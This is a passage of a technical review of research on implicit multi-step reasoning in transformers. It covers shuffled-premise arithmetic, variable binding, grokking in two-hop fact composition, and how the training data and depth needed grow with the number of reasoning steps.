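A problem can need fewer successive steps than it has operations. In the example, the multiplication and the subtraction do not depend on each other, so a network could do both at once. Ten operations can take from four to ten successive steps, depending on how the expression branches. High accuracy on ten-operation problems is therefore weaker evidence of long serial computation than the operation count suggests, and any algebraic shortcut would weaken it further.

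Mano also uses far more data. Allen-Zhu generated new problems throughout training, which works out at roughly 300 million for the ten-operation dataset, compared with 202,000 in the ordered experiment. The test problems always have the maximum number of operations and come from the training distribution. Allen-Zhu left out longer problems because performance on them depends too much on random seeds and the order of training. The Mano results therefore don't show whether the learned procedure extends to new lengths, which was one of the more striking findings with ordered sums.

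Networks trained on a mix of short and long expressions master the short ones first. Their progress from one length to the next depends partly on chance. Even with eight runs per network, using two random seeds and four learning rates, smaller networks sometimes beat larger ones. Adding a Canon layer, which mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, let a transformer do as well with 13 operations as it had with 10 without it. Allen-Zhu attributes the gain to faster learning and warns that failure within a fixed training budget does not mean that a network could never learn the task.

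*CHASE* (2026) tested Mamba layers, which replace attention with a stored state that the network updates as it reads. A network that applied the same four layers six times was more accurate than one with 24 separate layers at all three levels of difficulty, the hardest of which had up to 24 operations. The 24-layer network could represent anything the looped one could by repeating the same four sets of weights, so its lower accuracy must come from the weights it learned in training.

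Looping also lets researchers see how much computation a problem needs. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained a four-layer transformer to apply its layers up to six times, and read an answer after each pass. They used expressions of up to ten operations and removed the token that normally gives the length, so that the network could not use it as a cue to difficulty. Early passes were enough for some expressions, but harder ones needed later passes. The answers evidently develop in stages, but a parallel procedure also needs more stages for more deeply nested expressions. This pattern alone therefore cannot show that the network evaluates operations one at a time.

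## What does a model do when the order of the premises varies?

The network that solved the ordered sums could ignore the letters, because each equation always used the result of the one before it. When the equations can come in any order, only the letters show how they fit together. In "c = 4 + b, a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3", the second equation has to be solved first. Lin and colleagues trained another network on shuffled problems like this, and it did far worse. It seems to have learned mostly number chaining, which adds and subtracts the numbers as they stand. They conclude that transformers rely on shortcuts when working without written steps. Their follow-up experiments also allow a milder reading, that a network can learn the general rule but needs a great deal of data.

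### Shuffling the same problems

The second network has the same 12-layer design as the first, and its problems come from the same 25,000 templates for each length. For this network, Lin and colleagues listed each template's equations in up to five orders, always with the question last, which raised the number of training problems from about 202,000 to about 850,000. They tested the network on problems in forward order (the order of calculation), reverse order and random order.

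| Steps | Accuracy across the three test orders | Problems that never subtract a variable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 81–87% | 56% |
| 4 | 51–57% | 42% |
| 5 | 37–43% | 32% |
| 6 (longer than in training) | 19–23% | 24% |

The last column is calculated from the one-in-four chance that a step after the first subtracts its variable. It is also roughly the accuracy number chaining would achieve, because chaining is right on the remaining problems only by luck, about one time in 23. As problems get longer, the network's accuracy falls towards that of chaining.

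Accuracy also depends heavily on how many equations have the variable as subtrahend:

| Variables subtracted | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 90–92% |
| 1 | 73–83% | 15–33% | 9–20% |
| 2 | 15–35% | 8% | 3–4% |
| 3 | – | 8–12% | 2–5% |
| 4 | – | – | 2–3% |

Each figure comes from 100 problems per test order, so differences of a few points mean little. On five-step problems, the network's accuracy falls from about 90% to 20% or less when one variable is subtracted, and to chance when two or more are. The network trained on ordered problems subtracted variables with little loss of accuracy even at seven steps, so subtracting a variable is not hard in itself.

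An example shows what goes wrong:

c = 9 − b, a = 5 + 7, b = a − 4, c?

Here a is 12, b is 8 and c is 1. Number chaining gives 9 + 5 + 7 − 4 = 17. The correct sum is 9 − 5 − 7 + 4 = 1, because the minus sign before b flips the sign of every number that goes into b. To get this right, the network has to identify the 5, the 7 and the 4 as parts of b, which it can do only by using the letters. If the first equation were c = b − 9, each number would keep the sign in front of it, and the network would not need to track how the equations connect.

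Number chaining also explains why the test order made little difference, since a sum is the same whichever number comes first. Lin and colleagues count this as support for their account, but it is weak evidence because a network that tracked variables perfectly would also do equally well in every order. The fall in accuracy with subtracted variables is much better evidence for it.

Even so, this network must have learned more than number chaining. It solved every two-step problem, including the quarter that subtract a variable. It also solved most three-step problems with one subtracted variable, where chaining would almost always give the wrong answer. The amount of training data may explain why it did so much better on short problems. Ignoring the choice of letters, 25,000 templates cover roughly a third of all possible two-step problems, about 0.5% of three-step problems, and a far smaller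 share of longer ones.

### Patching a pretrained version

To see how the shortcut works inside a network, Lin and colleagues again used activation patching. The network trained from scratch was too inaccurate for this, so they took GPT-2 Medium, a larger network with 24 layers that had already learned from ordinary text, and trained it on the shuffled problems before patching it. They worked mainly with three-step problems, because the network was less reliable on longer ones, and then checked some four-step problems.

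The researchers changed the first number in each problem and compared four equation forms (3 + a, a + 3, a − 3 and 3 − a). In the first three, the answer depended on states at the number tokens and at the output, and swapping the state at the variable's token had no visible effect. In 3 − a, swapping that state did affect the answer. The pattern for the first three forms was the same in every premise order, and the difference between those forms and 3 − a also appeared in four-step problems.

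This fits number chaining well. If nothing subtracts the variable, the first number can contribute to the answer without passing through a. But the fourth form suggests that the network has a second procedure, which uses the variable, for cases where chaining would fail. Lin and colleagues infer that the network needs the variable's value there, but the patches show only that the answer depends on the state at that token, which might instead hold information about which signs to flip. A comparison like the one they made on ordered problems, with different numbers but the same value for a, could help settle this.

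The patching also cannot explain the failures of the network trained from scratch, because the pretrained one behaves quite differently on five-step problems.

### More layers, more data and a better start

A lack of depth is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Tian and colleagues also worked out how the order of a list affects the number of lookups that attention can chain together, and found that sorted lists are the worst case. If the links 1 → 2 and 3 → 4 come first and 2 → 3 comes last, attention can join the last link to both of its neighbours in a single layer, whereas in a sorted list it can join a link only to the one before it. The 2,047 lookups that twelve layers can cover in a sorted list are therefore a minimum for any order, if the network is wide enough. The best orders could raise the limit for L layers to as much as (3^(L − 1) − 1)/2. The analysis leaves out the arithmetic,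 but five steps are far below even the minimum.

When Lin and colleagues trained models from scratch, doubling the number of layers from 12 to 24 did not improve accuracy. Among pretrained GPT-2 models, the medium size did better than the small one (124 million parameters), but larger sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than the medium one.

Showing each problem in more orders did not help much either. In early runs, GPT-2 Medium was trained on sets with one, five, ten or all possible orders per template, up to 7.6 million problems. With every order included, the network quickly overfitted, meaning its error on new problems rose while it kept fitting the training data. However, the largest set only rearranges the same 25,000 templates per length, so it adds no new calculations.

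Pretrained weights and new templates made a much bigger difference. The table shows accuracy on five-step problems across the three test orders. Its first row shows how often each kind of problem appears in training, which follows from the one-in-four chance at each step.

| | None subtracted | 1 | 2 | 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of five-step training problems | 32% | 42% | 21% | 5% | 0.4% |
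| 12 layers, from scratch | 90–92% | 9–20% | 3–4% | 2–5% | 2–3% |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained | 100% | 90–99% | 83–99% | 6–97% | 2–8% |
| The same, 50,000 templates per length | 100% | 97–100% | 92–97% | 70–89% | 24–26% |
| The same, 500,000 five-step templates | 100% | 100% | 95–100% | 81–92% | 44–47% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 99–100% | 89–98% | 79–98% | 62–90% | 40–69% |

Lin and colleagues emphasise the last column. They say that more data can "slightly boost" performance at lengths seen in training, but that the network still cannot really track variables. This understates the improvement. Accuracy rose from about chance to nearly half on problems where every variable is a subtrahend, and became almost perfect on problems with one or two subtracted variables. Number chaining would fail on nearly all of those problems.

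The last column is also a hard test because problems that subtract all four variables are rare in training. A training set of 25,000 five-step templates has only about 98 of them, one of 50,000 has about 195, and one of 500,000 has nearly 2,000. Accuracy rises with these numbers, as one would expect if the network were still short of examples. But rarity does not explain the failure of the network trained from scratch, which also failed on problems with one subtracted variable, the most common kind.

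Premise order also affects the pretrained networks' accuracy. With three subtracted variables and 25,000 templates, GPT-2 Medium scored 97% in forward order, 35% in random order and 6% in reverse. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a more recent language model from Alibaba, did better in reverse order (90%) than in forward order (62%). Neither a network that only chains numbers nor one with a fully general rule would show such a difference between orders. These networks seem to have learned something in between, perhaps a set of procedures that each cover some orders and some patterns of signs.

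### Why a pretrained start might help

In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) trained networks to give the value of every variable in shuffled chains such as "a = +1; b = −a; e = +b; d = −f; c = +d; f = +e", where every value is 1 or −1. A pretrained network learned the task faster than one starting from random weights and handled longer chains better.

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the pretrained network relied on having learned the meanings of "=" and "−". It did not, since replacing them with arbitrary symbols made no difference. They then found attention heads that link identical tokens wherever they occur and can therefore connect two mentions of the same variable. Other heads link neighbouring tokens and can carry a value across an equation. A new network trained to imitate these two attention patterns on random data gained much of the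 pretrained network's advantage without training on ordinary text.

If the same is true of GPT-2, pretraining helps with shuffled arithmetic because the network already has a way to match letters. This would mean that a network trained from scratch in the ordinary way has trouble learning the matching operation, even though it has the capacity for it. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

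The experiment also shows that networks starting from random weights can solve shuffled chains of 12 steps almost perfectly, at least on new problems of the same length. But they had two large advantages over Lin and colleagues' network, because their attention ran both forwards and backwards and their training data labelled every variable instead of only the last one. The chains also involve only sign changes, with no numbers to add.

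The networks learned the last variable in the chain before almost all of the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these networks also used a heuristic, counting the minus signs. The count gives the right value for the last variable whatever the order of the premises, but finding the values in the middle requires knowing which signs come earlier in the chain. When training labelled only the first five variables and the last one, the networks did worse on the unlabelled variables between them.

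Networks that reuse one set of weights at every layer did better on longer chains. After training on labels for the first six variables of a 12-variable chain, such a network was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth, while an ordinary network was only somewhat better than chance on the seventh. Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, found a similar gap when they trained networks on four steps and tested them on five and six. In the network with shared weights, attention from each equation went mostly to the one before it in the chain. This is what one would expect if the network repeats a single step in a loop, but Redman and colleagues say that proving it would take further tests. In the ordinary network, attention in later layers concentrated on a single token in the first equation, which the researchers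 interpret as a sign of a shortcut.

### Networks that learn to track variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) provide the strongest evidence that direct training can move a model beyond a heuristic, in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* They trained a 12-layer network from scratch on short programs. Each program has 16 assignments, such as k = 2, j = k and w = j, followed by a question about one variable, which the network must answer with a single digit. The answer is up to four assignments away, and many of the lines are irrelevant, so the network cannot identify the lines to follow by position alone.

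Training went through distinct stages:

1. For the first 800 steps the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy stayed around 12%.
2. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, where it remained until about step 14,000. The network mostly picked the number on the first or second line, which often works because long chains tend to start near the top.
3. Accuracy then rose again, passing 99%, and exceeded 99.9% by the end of training at step 105,400. It was high for every chain length and every position of the answer.

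At training step 10,000, the network showed only the heuristic. In the finished network, patching showed the number moving from one assignment to the next, mainly in layers 6 to 9, although the signal was hard to follow through the longest chains. One attention head took part in both the second and third hops, so the hops do not use entirely separate components. Wu and colleagues also found that one part of the hidden state held numbers and another held variable names. Swapping only one of these parts between problems changed the answer as expected about 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names.

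After training, the network still copied the answer straight to the output if it was on the first line. It used the slower procedure only when this heuristic would give the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues' patching results show a similar division, with one route for ordinary equations and another for subtracted variables.

These results contradict any general claim that transformers cannot learn to track variables without written steps. They do not directly contradict the arithmetic result, because Wu and colleagues' network only has to copy values, not calculate with them. Their programs also define every variable before using it, whereas shuffled premises can use a variable before defining it.

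That second difference matters because attention in GPT-like networks covers only the current and earlier tokens. Suppose a problem lists c = 4 − b, then b = 3 − a, then a = 6 + 2. At the end of the first equation, the network has no value for b. It could combine the first two equations into c = 1 + a, then substitute a = 8 to get c = 9. In forward order, it could compute each variable's value as its equation arrives. A network trained on mixed orders has to handle both cases, and sometimes also equations that connect only once the last one arrives.

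Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, tested the effect of removing this restriction. Their problems consist of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and the network has to decide whether a given statement follows. Letting the tokens of the problem attend to each other in both directions raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 8 percentage points on average, with a margin of error of 7 points. Adding written proofs as a second training target raised it by about 19 points. With both changes and more layers, up to 128, direct answers became about as accurate as written reasoning on proofs no deeper than those in training, but written reasoning still did better on deeper proofs. Because the network trained partly on written proofs, these results do not show that training on direct answers alone would work as well.

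Networks trained to find paths can also learn general procedures. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) trained a small network to find paths through trees whose links came in shuffled order. The network learned to start from the goal and move up the tree one link per layer. When a path was too long for this, it also traced links from several other points at once. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that success in a related task depends heavily on the mix of training problems. A network trained on problems with an even spread of search distances did almost perfectly on every test set, but training on less balanced collections gave less consistent results. Even with balanced training on distances of up to 12, the network extended only to 13 and 14.

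### How to tell inability from cost

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the shuffled arithmetic experiment. The evidence so far suggests that a transformer can learn more than number chaining from shuffled premises, but that it needs either a lot of data or help from pretraining. It does not yet show that any network has learned the fully general rule.

Even if a network scored well after training on more templates, this would not show that it had a rule for working out the signs. A five-step problem has 162 possible patterns of addition and subtraction, counting a + 3 and 3 + a as the same, and 120 possible orders, which makes 19,440 combinations. With enough data, a network could learn the right signs for many of these combinations separately, and would then score well on new numbers without such a rule.

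A better experiment would generate new problems throughout training, make each number of subtracted variables equally common, and leave some sign patterns out of training. If accuracy on the missing patterns kept rising with more data, that would suggest the network was learning a general rule, but one that needs a lot of data. If accuracy rose only on patterns seen in training, the network would probably have learned more special cases. If accuracy levelled off early even on the patterns seen in training, Lin and colleagues' pessimism would seem more justified, at least for networks of that size.

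Balancing the data could also make training harder, because it removes the easy problems that number chaining can solve. Vompa and Tammet saw a similar effect when they added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, so that surface features no longer predicted the answer. At the depths seen in training, this improved direct answers by about 7 points if the network also trained on written proofs, but not otherwise. They suggest that a network that depends on shortcuts may have nothing useful to learn from once the shortcuts are gone. The arithmetic experiment would therefore need a second version with labels for the intermediate results. If only that version succeeded, the obstacle would be the lack of guidance in direct training rather than the shuffled order itself.

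## When does a model stop memorising answers and learn to combine facts?

Researchers often stop training a network once it overfits, as GPT-2 Medium did on the shuffled sums, but Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that further training can help. On small artificial data sets, some networks fitted the training data while still at chance level on new problems, then reached perfect accuracy on new problems much later. This late improvement, called grokking, took more training when the data set was smaller.

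In Wang and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned through grokking to combine most of their stored facts, but not all of them, even after very long training.

### Fitting the data first

The main network has eight layers. The 40,000 training facts form a random graph that links 2,000 entities through 200 relations. The network is trained on each fact individually, and 38,000 of the facts also appear in two-hop questions like "Barack's wife is born in". The other 2,000 facts are isolated, meaning they appear in training only on their own.

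The training set has 7.2 two-hop questions for each of the 38,000 facts, or 273,600 in total. This is a little over a third of the roughly 722,000 questions those facts could form. The ID test uses questions from the rest, and the OOD test uses questions that combine two isolated facts.

After about 14,000 training steps of 512 examples each (about 23 passes through the data), the network scored over 99% on its training data. But its accuracy on new in-distribution questions had never exceeded 9.2%, and it became almost perfect on them only after about 50 times as many steps (more than 1,100 passes). It still scored zero on out-of-distribution questions after 2 million steps.

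The length of the delay depends on the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts. With 18 questions per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new in-distribution questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was practically no delay. But that training set contains about 95% of the possible questions. When Wang and colleagues changed the number of entities and kept the ratio at 9, the delay stayed the same relative to the time needed to fit the data. They therefore reject an earlier idea that grokking depends on reaching a critical amount of data, and argue that it depends on the mix of data.

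The ratio is also the average number of times each fact appears as the second hop of a training question. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) found evidence that this number matters. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, they trained a similar network on a graph of the same size, also with a ratio of 7.2. Partway through grokking, the network was more accurate on questions whose second fact had appeared more often as a second hop in training.

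### How the second lookup forms

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and a form of activation patching to see what changes during grokking. With the patching, they counted how often swapping a single hidden state changed the answer.

In the fully trained network, the two lookups happen in different layers. For the three-token question "Barack, wife, born in", the hidden state at "wife" represents Michelle, the bridge entity, by layer 5. The state at "born in" still mostly represents the relation itself. Later layers combine the two to retrieve Michelle's birth year, 1964.

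When the network had only just fitted its training data, the logit lens already showed Michelle at "wife", but swapping that state hardly affected the answer. During grokking, swapping it came to have a much stronger effect. Wang and colleagues infer that the network first memorised the answer to each whole question and then gradually built the second lookup in its upper layers.

In Ye and colleagues' network, the logit lens could read 92% of the bridge entities for non-isolated facts before the network could answer new two-hop questions. This is unsurprising, because training on single facts teaches the network to predict "Michelle" at "wife". Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the state at "wife" is the same whether or not "born in" follows.

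The bridge entity can also become unreadable while the network still uses it. Ye and colleagues trained a network on all the usual two-hop questions but left out the single facts behind them, keeping only the isolated ones. At first the network could answer some of the missing single facts, but it later lost this ability while its accuracy on two-hop questions kept rising. Failing to read the bridge entity therefore does not show that the network has skipped a step.

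A better guide was whether the network represented the same entity similarly across questions. Ye and colleagues compared layer-5 states from different questions with the same bridge entity and found that they became more alike as accuracy on new questions rose. In a larger network, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the states became similar well before accuracy improved, so a consistent representation seems to help but is not enough without the second lookup.

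### Why combining facts can replace memorisation

Wang and colleagues explain the switch by comparing how much the network must store under each method. Memorising everything requires storing the 40,000 single facts and the 273,600 answers to two-hop questions, or 313,600 items. Combining facts requires storing the 40,000 facts in the lower layers and a second copy of up to 38,000 of them in the upper layers, or at most 78,000 items. With 18 questions per fact, memorising would require 724,000 items, while combining would still require at most 78,000.

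Memorisation may come first because the network can memorise answers one at a time, whereas the second lookup becomes useful only once several parts work together. Training then continues to push the network towards the simpler solution, partly through weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Stronger weight decay made grokking faster, as this explanation predicts. The explanation also fits the effect of the ratio, since extra questions add many more facts to store when the network memorises answers than when it combines facts. But the number of stored facts is only a rough substitute for the complexity of a solution, which Wang and colleagues did not measure directly.

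Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already connected grokking to the overall size of a network's weights. They found that training error is typically low for any weight size above some threshold, while test error is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data immediately and generalize only after its weights have shrunk. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from some of the artificial tasks where it was first observed.

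Ye and colleagues also found that a network can learn to combine facts without seeing them individually. They trained a network only on two-hop questions, so it never saw single facts such as "Barack's wife is Michelle", but it still learned to answer new questions that relied on such facts. It took longer to learn this than a network that also saw the single facts, probably because single facts provide a ready-made representation of each bridge entity.

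### Facts that work only as the first hop

Wang and colleagues' OOD questions combine two isolated facts, so a score of zero does not show which lookup fails. Ye and colleagues tested the two positions separately:

| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | Succeeds after a delay |
| Isolated | Used in two-hop training | Succeeds later still |
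| Used in two-hop training | Isolated | Fails |
| Isolated | Isolated | Fails |

Success with an isolated first fact took up to three weeks of training. It appeared when isolated facts made up 5% or 20% of the total, but not when they made up 50% or 70%. Ye and colleagues call this success illusory because it depends on the network representing a bridge entity, such as Michelle, the same way whichever fact led to it. That seems too harsh, since a general method would need this shared representation.

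The network fails on isolated second facts because of where it stores them. Training on an isolated fact leads the lower layers to store it, since that is enough to answer the single question. Nothing in training requires a copy in the upper layers, where the second lookup happens. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the bridge entity and the second relation were both present at layer 5 in the questions that failed, so the network had the inputs for the second lookup but apparently could not retrieve the fact.

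Ye and colleagues confirmed that a fact's position matters by removing some ordinary facts from the second hop of every training question. These facts still appeared in the first hop, but the network failed on new questions that used them in the second. Its performance on other questions did not change. To answer a new question, the network needs training examples in which that question's second fact appears in the second hop, after some other fact. It does not need examples with the same pair of facts, although the researchers describe the requirement as exposure to specific compositions.

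In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same difference between the two positions and also examined the upper layers. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear map reproduced this conversion almost perfectly for single facts, but fitted two-hop questions much less well. This helps explain why training on an isolated fact thousands of times does not put a usable copy of it in the upper layers.

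They then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, giving them hidden states for the entity and relation instead of the usual tokens. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially without any new two-hop examples. This is strong evidence for the missing-copy explanation, because the training supplied the copy that was thought to be missing. Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers also helped, both in this study and in Wang and colleagues'.

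### Is the architecture to blame?

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the transformer's design, in which separate layers cannot share what they store. An ordinary transformer can still represent a solution, because it can store every fact twice. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found a way to train a transformer to reach such a solution.

The relation is the second token in a single fact, but the second relation in a two-hop question is the third token. Venuto and Venuto kept the original single facts and added a version of each with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved the relation to third place. They did not change the architecture or the set of two-hop questions. On a small graph with 200 entities and 20 relations, the network eventually reached full accuracy on questions that combine two isolated facts. Without the placeholder versions,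 its accuracy stayed near zero.

Showing only the isolated facts in the new format did not work. The ordinary facts also had to appear in it, which suggests that they connect the format to the two-hop questions. When only some of the isolated facts had placeholder versions, the improvement was partial. When Venuto and Venuto removed all two-hop training, the network could not answer even in-distribution questions.

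On the full graph of 2,000 entities, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy had begun to rise but was not yet perfect when training ended. Venuto and Venuto expect longer training to close the remaining gap, but they have not tested this. They also measured only accuracy, so we do not know whether the upper layers now hold the isolated facts or the network produces the answers in some other way.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports the same problem in a less abstract experiment, which used questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?", where the friend is one of 100,000 people. In most settings, networks that could name the friend and give the friend's birthday still rarely combined the two facts for people left out of two-hop training.

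### Comparing facts instead of chaining them

Wang and colleagues also trained the same eight-layer design to compare two entities on an attribute such as age, using 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each. Grokking occurred again, but this time the network also learned to compare entities using facts that had appeared in training only on their own.

Comparison differs because neither lookup depends on the other. The network finds both ages at the same time in its lower layers, and its upper layers only compare them. It needs to store each fact in only one place, so it can use an isolated fact as easily as any other.

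In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left some attribute values out of training entirely and gave the network comparisons between the affected entities and others whose values were included. To compare two affected entities, a person would have to search for others that link them. The network scored 99.3%, against 33% for guessing. It had worked out most of the missing values during training, so it could look them up when tested. A question that seems to need a long chain of reasoning may therefore need only a short computation when the model answers it.

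### Is grokking worth the wait?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* whether a network that has grokked reasons differently from one that has not. All their networks share weights across layers, which makes grokking on isolated facts possible. In the standard run, the network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. After another 200,000 steps, it could recover the bridge entities for questions that combine isolated facts, but it used them reliably only after about a million steps in total.

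The "non-grokked" network in this comparison is a separate network, to which He and colleagues gave additional training questions that paired each formerly isolated fact with ordinary facts, once in each position. Within 300,000 steps, whenever it correctly combined two of those facts, the logit lens showed the bridge entity in its middle layers, as in the grokked network. The researchers conclude that both networks follow the same reasoning path, and that grokking brings memorised facts into a path that already exists for other facts.

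The conclusion that enough two-hop data can replace long training is well supported and agrees with Wang and colleagues' result at 18 questions per fact. The claim that the paths are identical is less secure. It relies mainly on whether the bridge entity can be decoded with the logit lens, and Ye and colleagues found that this can be possible before a network uses the entity. The two networks also performed similarly when learning new facts, which is better evidence that they work alike but does not establish that every step is the same.

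He and colleagues also produced what they call fake grokking, by adding the extra questions only for the second position. Accuracy rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but they did not find the bridge entity with the logit lens. That alone would not rule out two lookups, but the network was also worse at combining new facts with old ones, so it had probably learned something less general.

Even the properly grokked network had trouble with new facts. After further training on 2,000 of them, it could often use a new fact immediately as the first hop, but not as the second, even though it recovered the correct bridge entity. This counts against the explanation based on missing copies, because a network that shares weights across layers does not need a second copy. The network may also need the bridge entity in the same form as when it learned the fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that weight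 sharing made these forms much more similar, but it may not do so for every new fact.

The three accounts agree that the second hop is harder to generalize, and that a network needs suitable training on facts in that position. They disagree mainly about what grokking adds. Wang and colleagues think it builds the second lookup, while He and colleagues think the lookup already exists and gradually extends to more facts. Both could be right about different stages, because Wang and colleagues studied how two-hop reasoning first appears on ordinary facts, while He and colleagues concentrated on how it later extends to isolated ones.

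### Learning to compose arithmetic operations

Experiments with simple arithmetic show that the starting weights can also determine whether a network memorises answers or learns to combine operations. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the input is a number followed by two symbols, each standing for an operation. If we call the symbols A to D, they stand for +5, +1, −2 and −8 respectively, so "30 A B" gives 36. No operation appears alone, so the network has to infer what each symbol does from the pairs.

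To distinguish composing from copying, the researchers gave one pair the wrong answer. C then D should subtract 10, but in the training data it subtracted 6. They left D then C out of the training data. A network that had learned the individual operations would subtract 10 for D then C, while one that treated it as C then D in a different order would subtract 6.

Networks with small starting weights mostly subtracted 10, and those with larger ones mostly subtracted 6. Some deep networks with very large starting weights did badly even on pairs from their training data. The researchers suggest that small weights make it easier to learn four operations than to store each pair separately. This resembles Wang and colleagues' efficiency argument, but here the starting weights can lead the network to the simpler solution without a long period of memorisation.

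*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, dropped the wrong answer and left both orders of C and D out of training. It set the spread of the starting weights to 1/n^γ, where n is the number of inputs to a layer, and varied γ. For a layer with 768 inputs, γ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give spreads of about 0.26, 0.036 and 0.005. With γ at 0.2, the networks did poorly on new examples of every kind. At 0.5 they handled familiar pairs but not new ones, and at 0.8 they handled both. More weight decay also helped, within limits.

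The benefit extended to ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 999. The researchers removed every sum in which both numbers lay between 400 and 600, so the network could not rely on similar examples. Networks with small starting weights or strong weight decay generally learned the removed sums, while those with large starting weights and little decay did not learn them perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues say that the successful networks calculate step by step, but their evidence may also fit a parallel shortcut. When they blocked information about the second operation, inputs with the same intermediate result, such as 25 + 5 and 29 + 1, led to similar hidden states. Every operation in this task adds a constant, so a network could add up the constants in any order, and its states might look just as similar. In the 2024 experiment, the first layer of a successful network combined the number with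 each operation separately, which looks more parallel than sequential.

In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) used operations whose order matters. Each of eight symbols stands for a random rearrangement of 16 items, and the network has to apply two in succession. Ali trained a two-layer network on 45 of the 64 possible pairs and tested it on the other 19. It scored 15% on these new pairs without weight decay and 91% with constant weight decay.

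The timing of weight decay also mattered. Ali tried weight decay four times as strong for only a quarter of the 20,000 training steps. It gave 93% when applied from step 5,000 to step 10,000, but only 15% when applied over the first 5,000 steps. Ali concludes that early weight decay has no effect, because neither memorisation nor composition has developed enough for it to favour one over the other.

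The detailed results do not fit that explanation well. Strong decay from step 400 to step 5,400 also gave 93%, and almost all of that period falls within the first 5,000 steps. If decay during the first 400 steps had no effect, strong decay over the first 5,000 steps should have worked about as well. Strong decay at the very beginning therefore seems to have done lasting harm. These results come from three or four runs per setting of a tiny network, so the exact boundary may not carry over to other cases.

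Ali also disputes the advice to make starting weights as small as possible. All 12 runs with moderate starting weights learned to compose, but only 8 of the 12 runs with smaller weights scored above 50%. In a simplified mathematical model, smaller weights slow down composition but not memorisation, so training may end before composition develops. Timing did not help in grokking on modular arithmetic, where well-chosen constant weight decay worked about five times faster.

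### From stored facts to sums in the prompt

The second-hop problem should be much less severe for the sums in earlier sections. A network that chains facts may need to store tens of thousands of arbitrary associations twice. For a chain of additions and subtractions modulo 23, each step needs only a table of 1,058 entries (23 possible values times 46 possible operations). The network could repeat this table in several layers without using much capacity.

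Training also covers the table well. In Lin and colleagues' 25,000 five-step templates, each combination of value and operation occurs about 24 times on average at the fifth step alone, more than three times as often as a fact appears as a second hop in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. The good results on ordered sums therefore don't conflict with the failure on isolated facts. A similarly difficult test could allow 8 − 3 only at the first step of training chains and then use it at later steps. A network with separate tables in different layers should fail this test, while one that has learned subtraction as a general operation should pass.

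The composite operations are a closer match, because the number is in the prompt and only the meanings of the symbols are in the weights. They suggest that Lin and colleagues' shuffled network might have done better with different starting weights or weight decay, and not only with more data. Grokking also raises the possibility that training ended too soon. However, a network trained on shuffled sums has to match variables and track signs, which none of the experiments on stored facts or composite operations require. Longer training might strengthen number chaining instead of replacing it, because the chaining rule takes little capacity to store and already gives the right answer to about a third of five-step problems.

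## How much more data and depth does each extra step need?

Yao and colleagues trained networks to answer questions that chain two, three or four stored facts, or "hops", with no written steps. They conclude that the amount of training data must grow exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers linearly. Their results show a steep rise in data, but it is less certain that the rise is exponential. Other ways of training avoid much of the increase.

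### Counting the training questions

The larger of the two data sets has 500 entities and 20 relations. The entities are divided into five levels of 100, and each relation links every entity to a random one on the next level up. Questions start from the bottom level, so a four-hop question ends at the top. The training data includes every individual fact, written in short profiles ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert, Jennifer's teacher is William"), and a sample of the possible questions with their answers. The test uses questions left out of that sample.

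Yao and colleagues trained a separate 12-layer GPT-2 from random weights for each number of hops. They counted the 20,000 questions in the two-hop training set as one unit of data, and used up to 100 units for questions with more hops to see how many units it took for accuracy to pass 80%. The smaller data set has 250 entities and 10 relations, and its unit is 4,000 questions.

| Data set | Hops | Possible questions | Smallest successful training set | Units | Share of possible questions |
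|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 50% |
| Large | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 10 | 25% |
| Large | 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100 | 12.5% |
| Small | 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 80% |
| Small | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 5 | 40% |
| Small | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 20 | 16% |

The change from failure to success is sudden. On the large data set, four-hop accuracy rose from 6% with 50 units to 100% with 100 units. As questions get longer, the network needs a smaller share of the possible questions, but the number of possible questions grows so fast that the number it needs still rises steeply.

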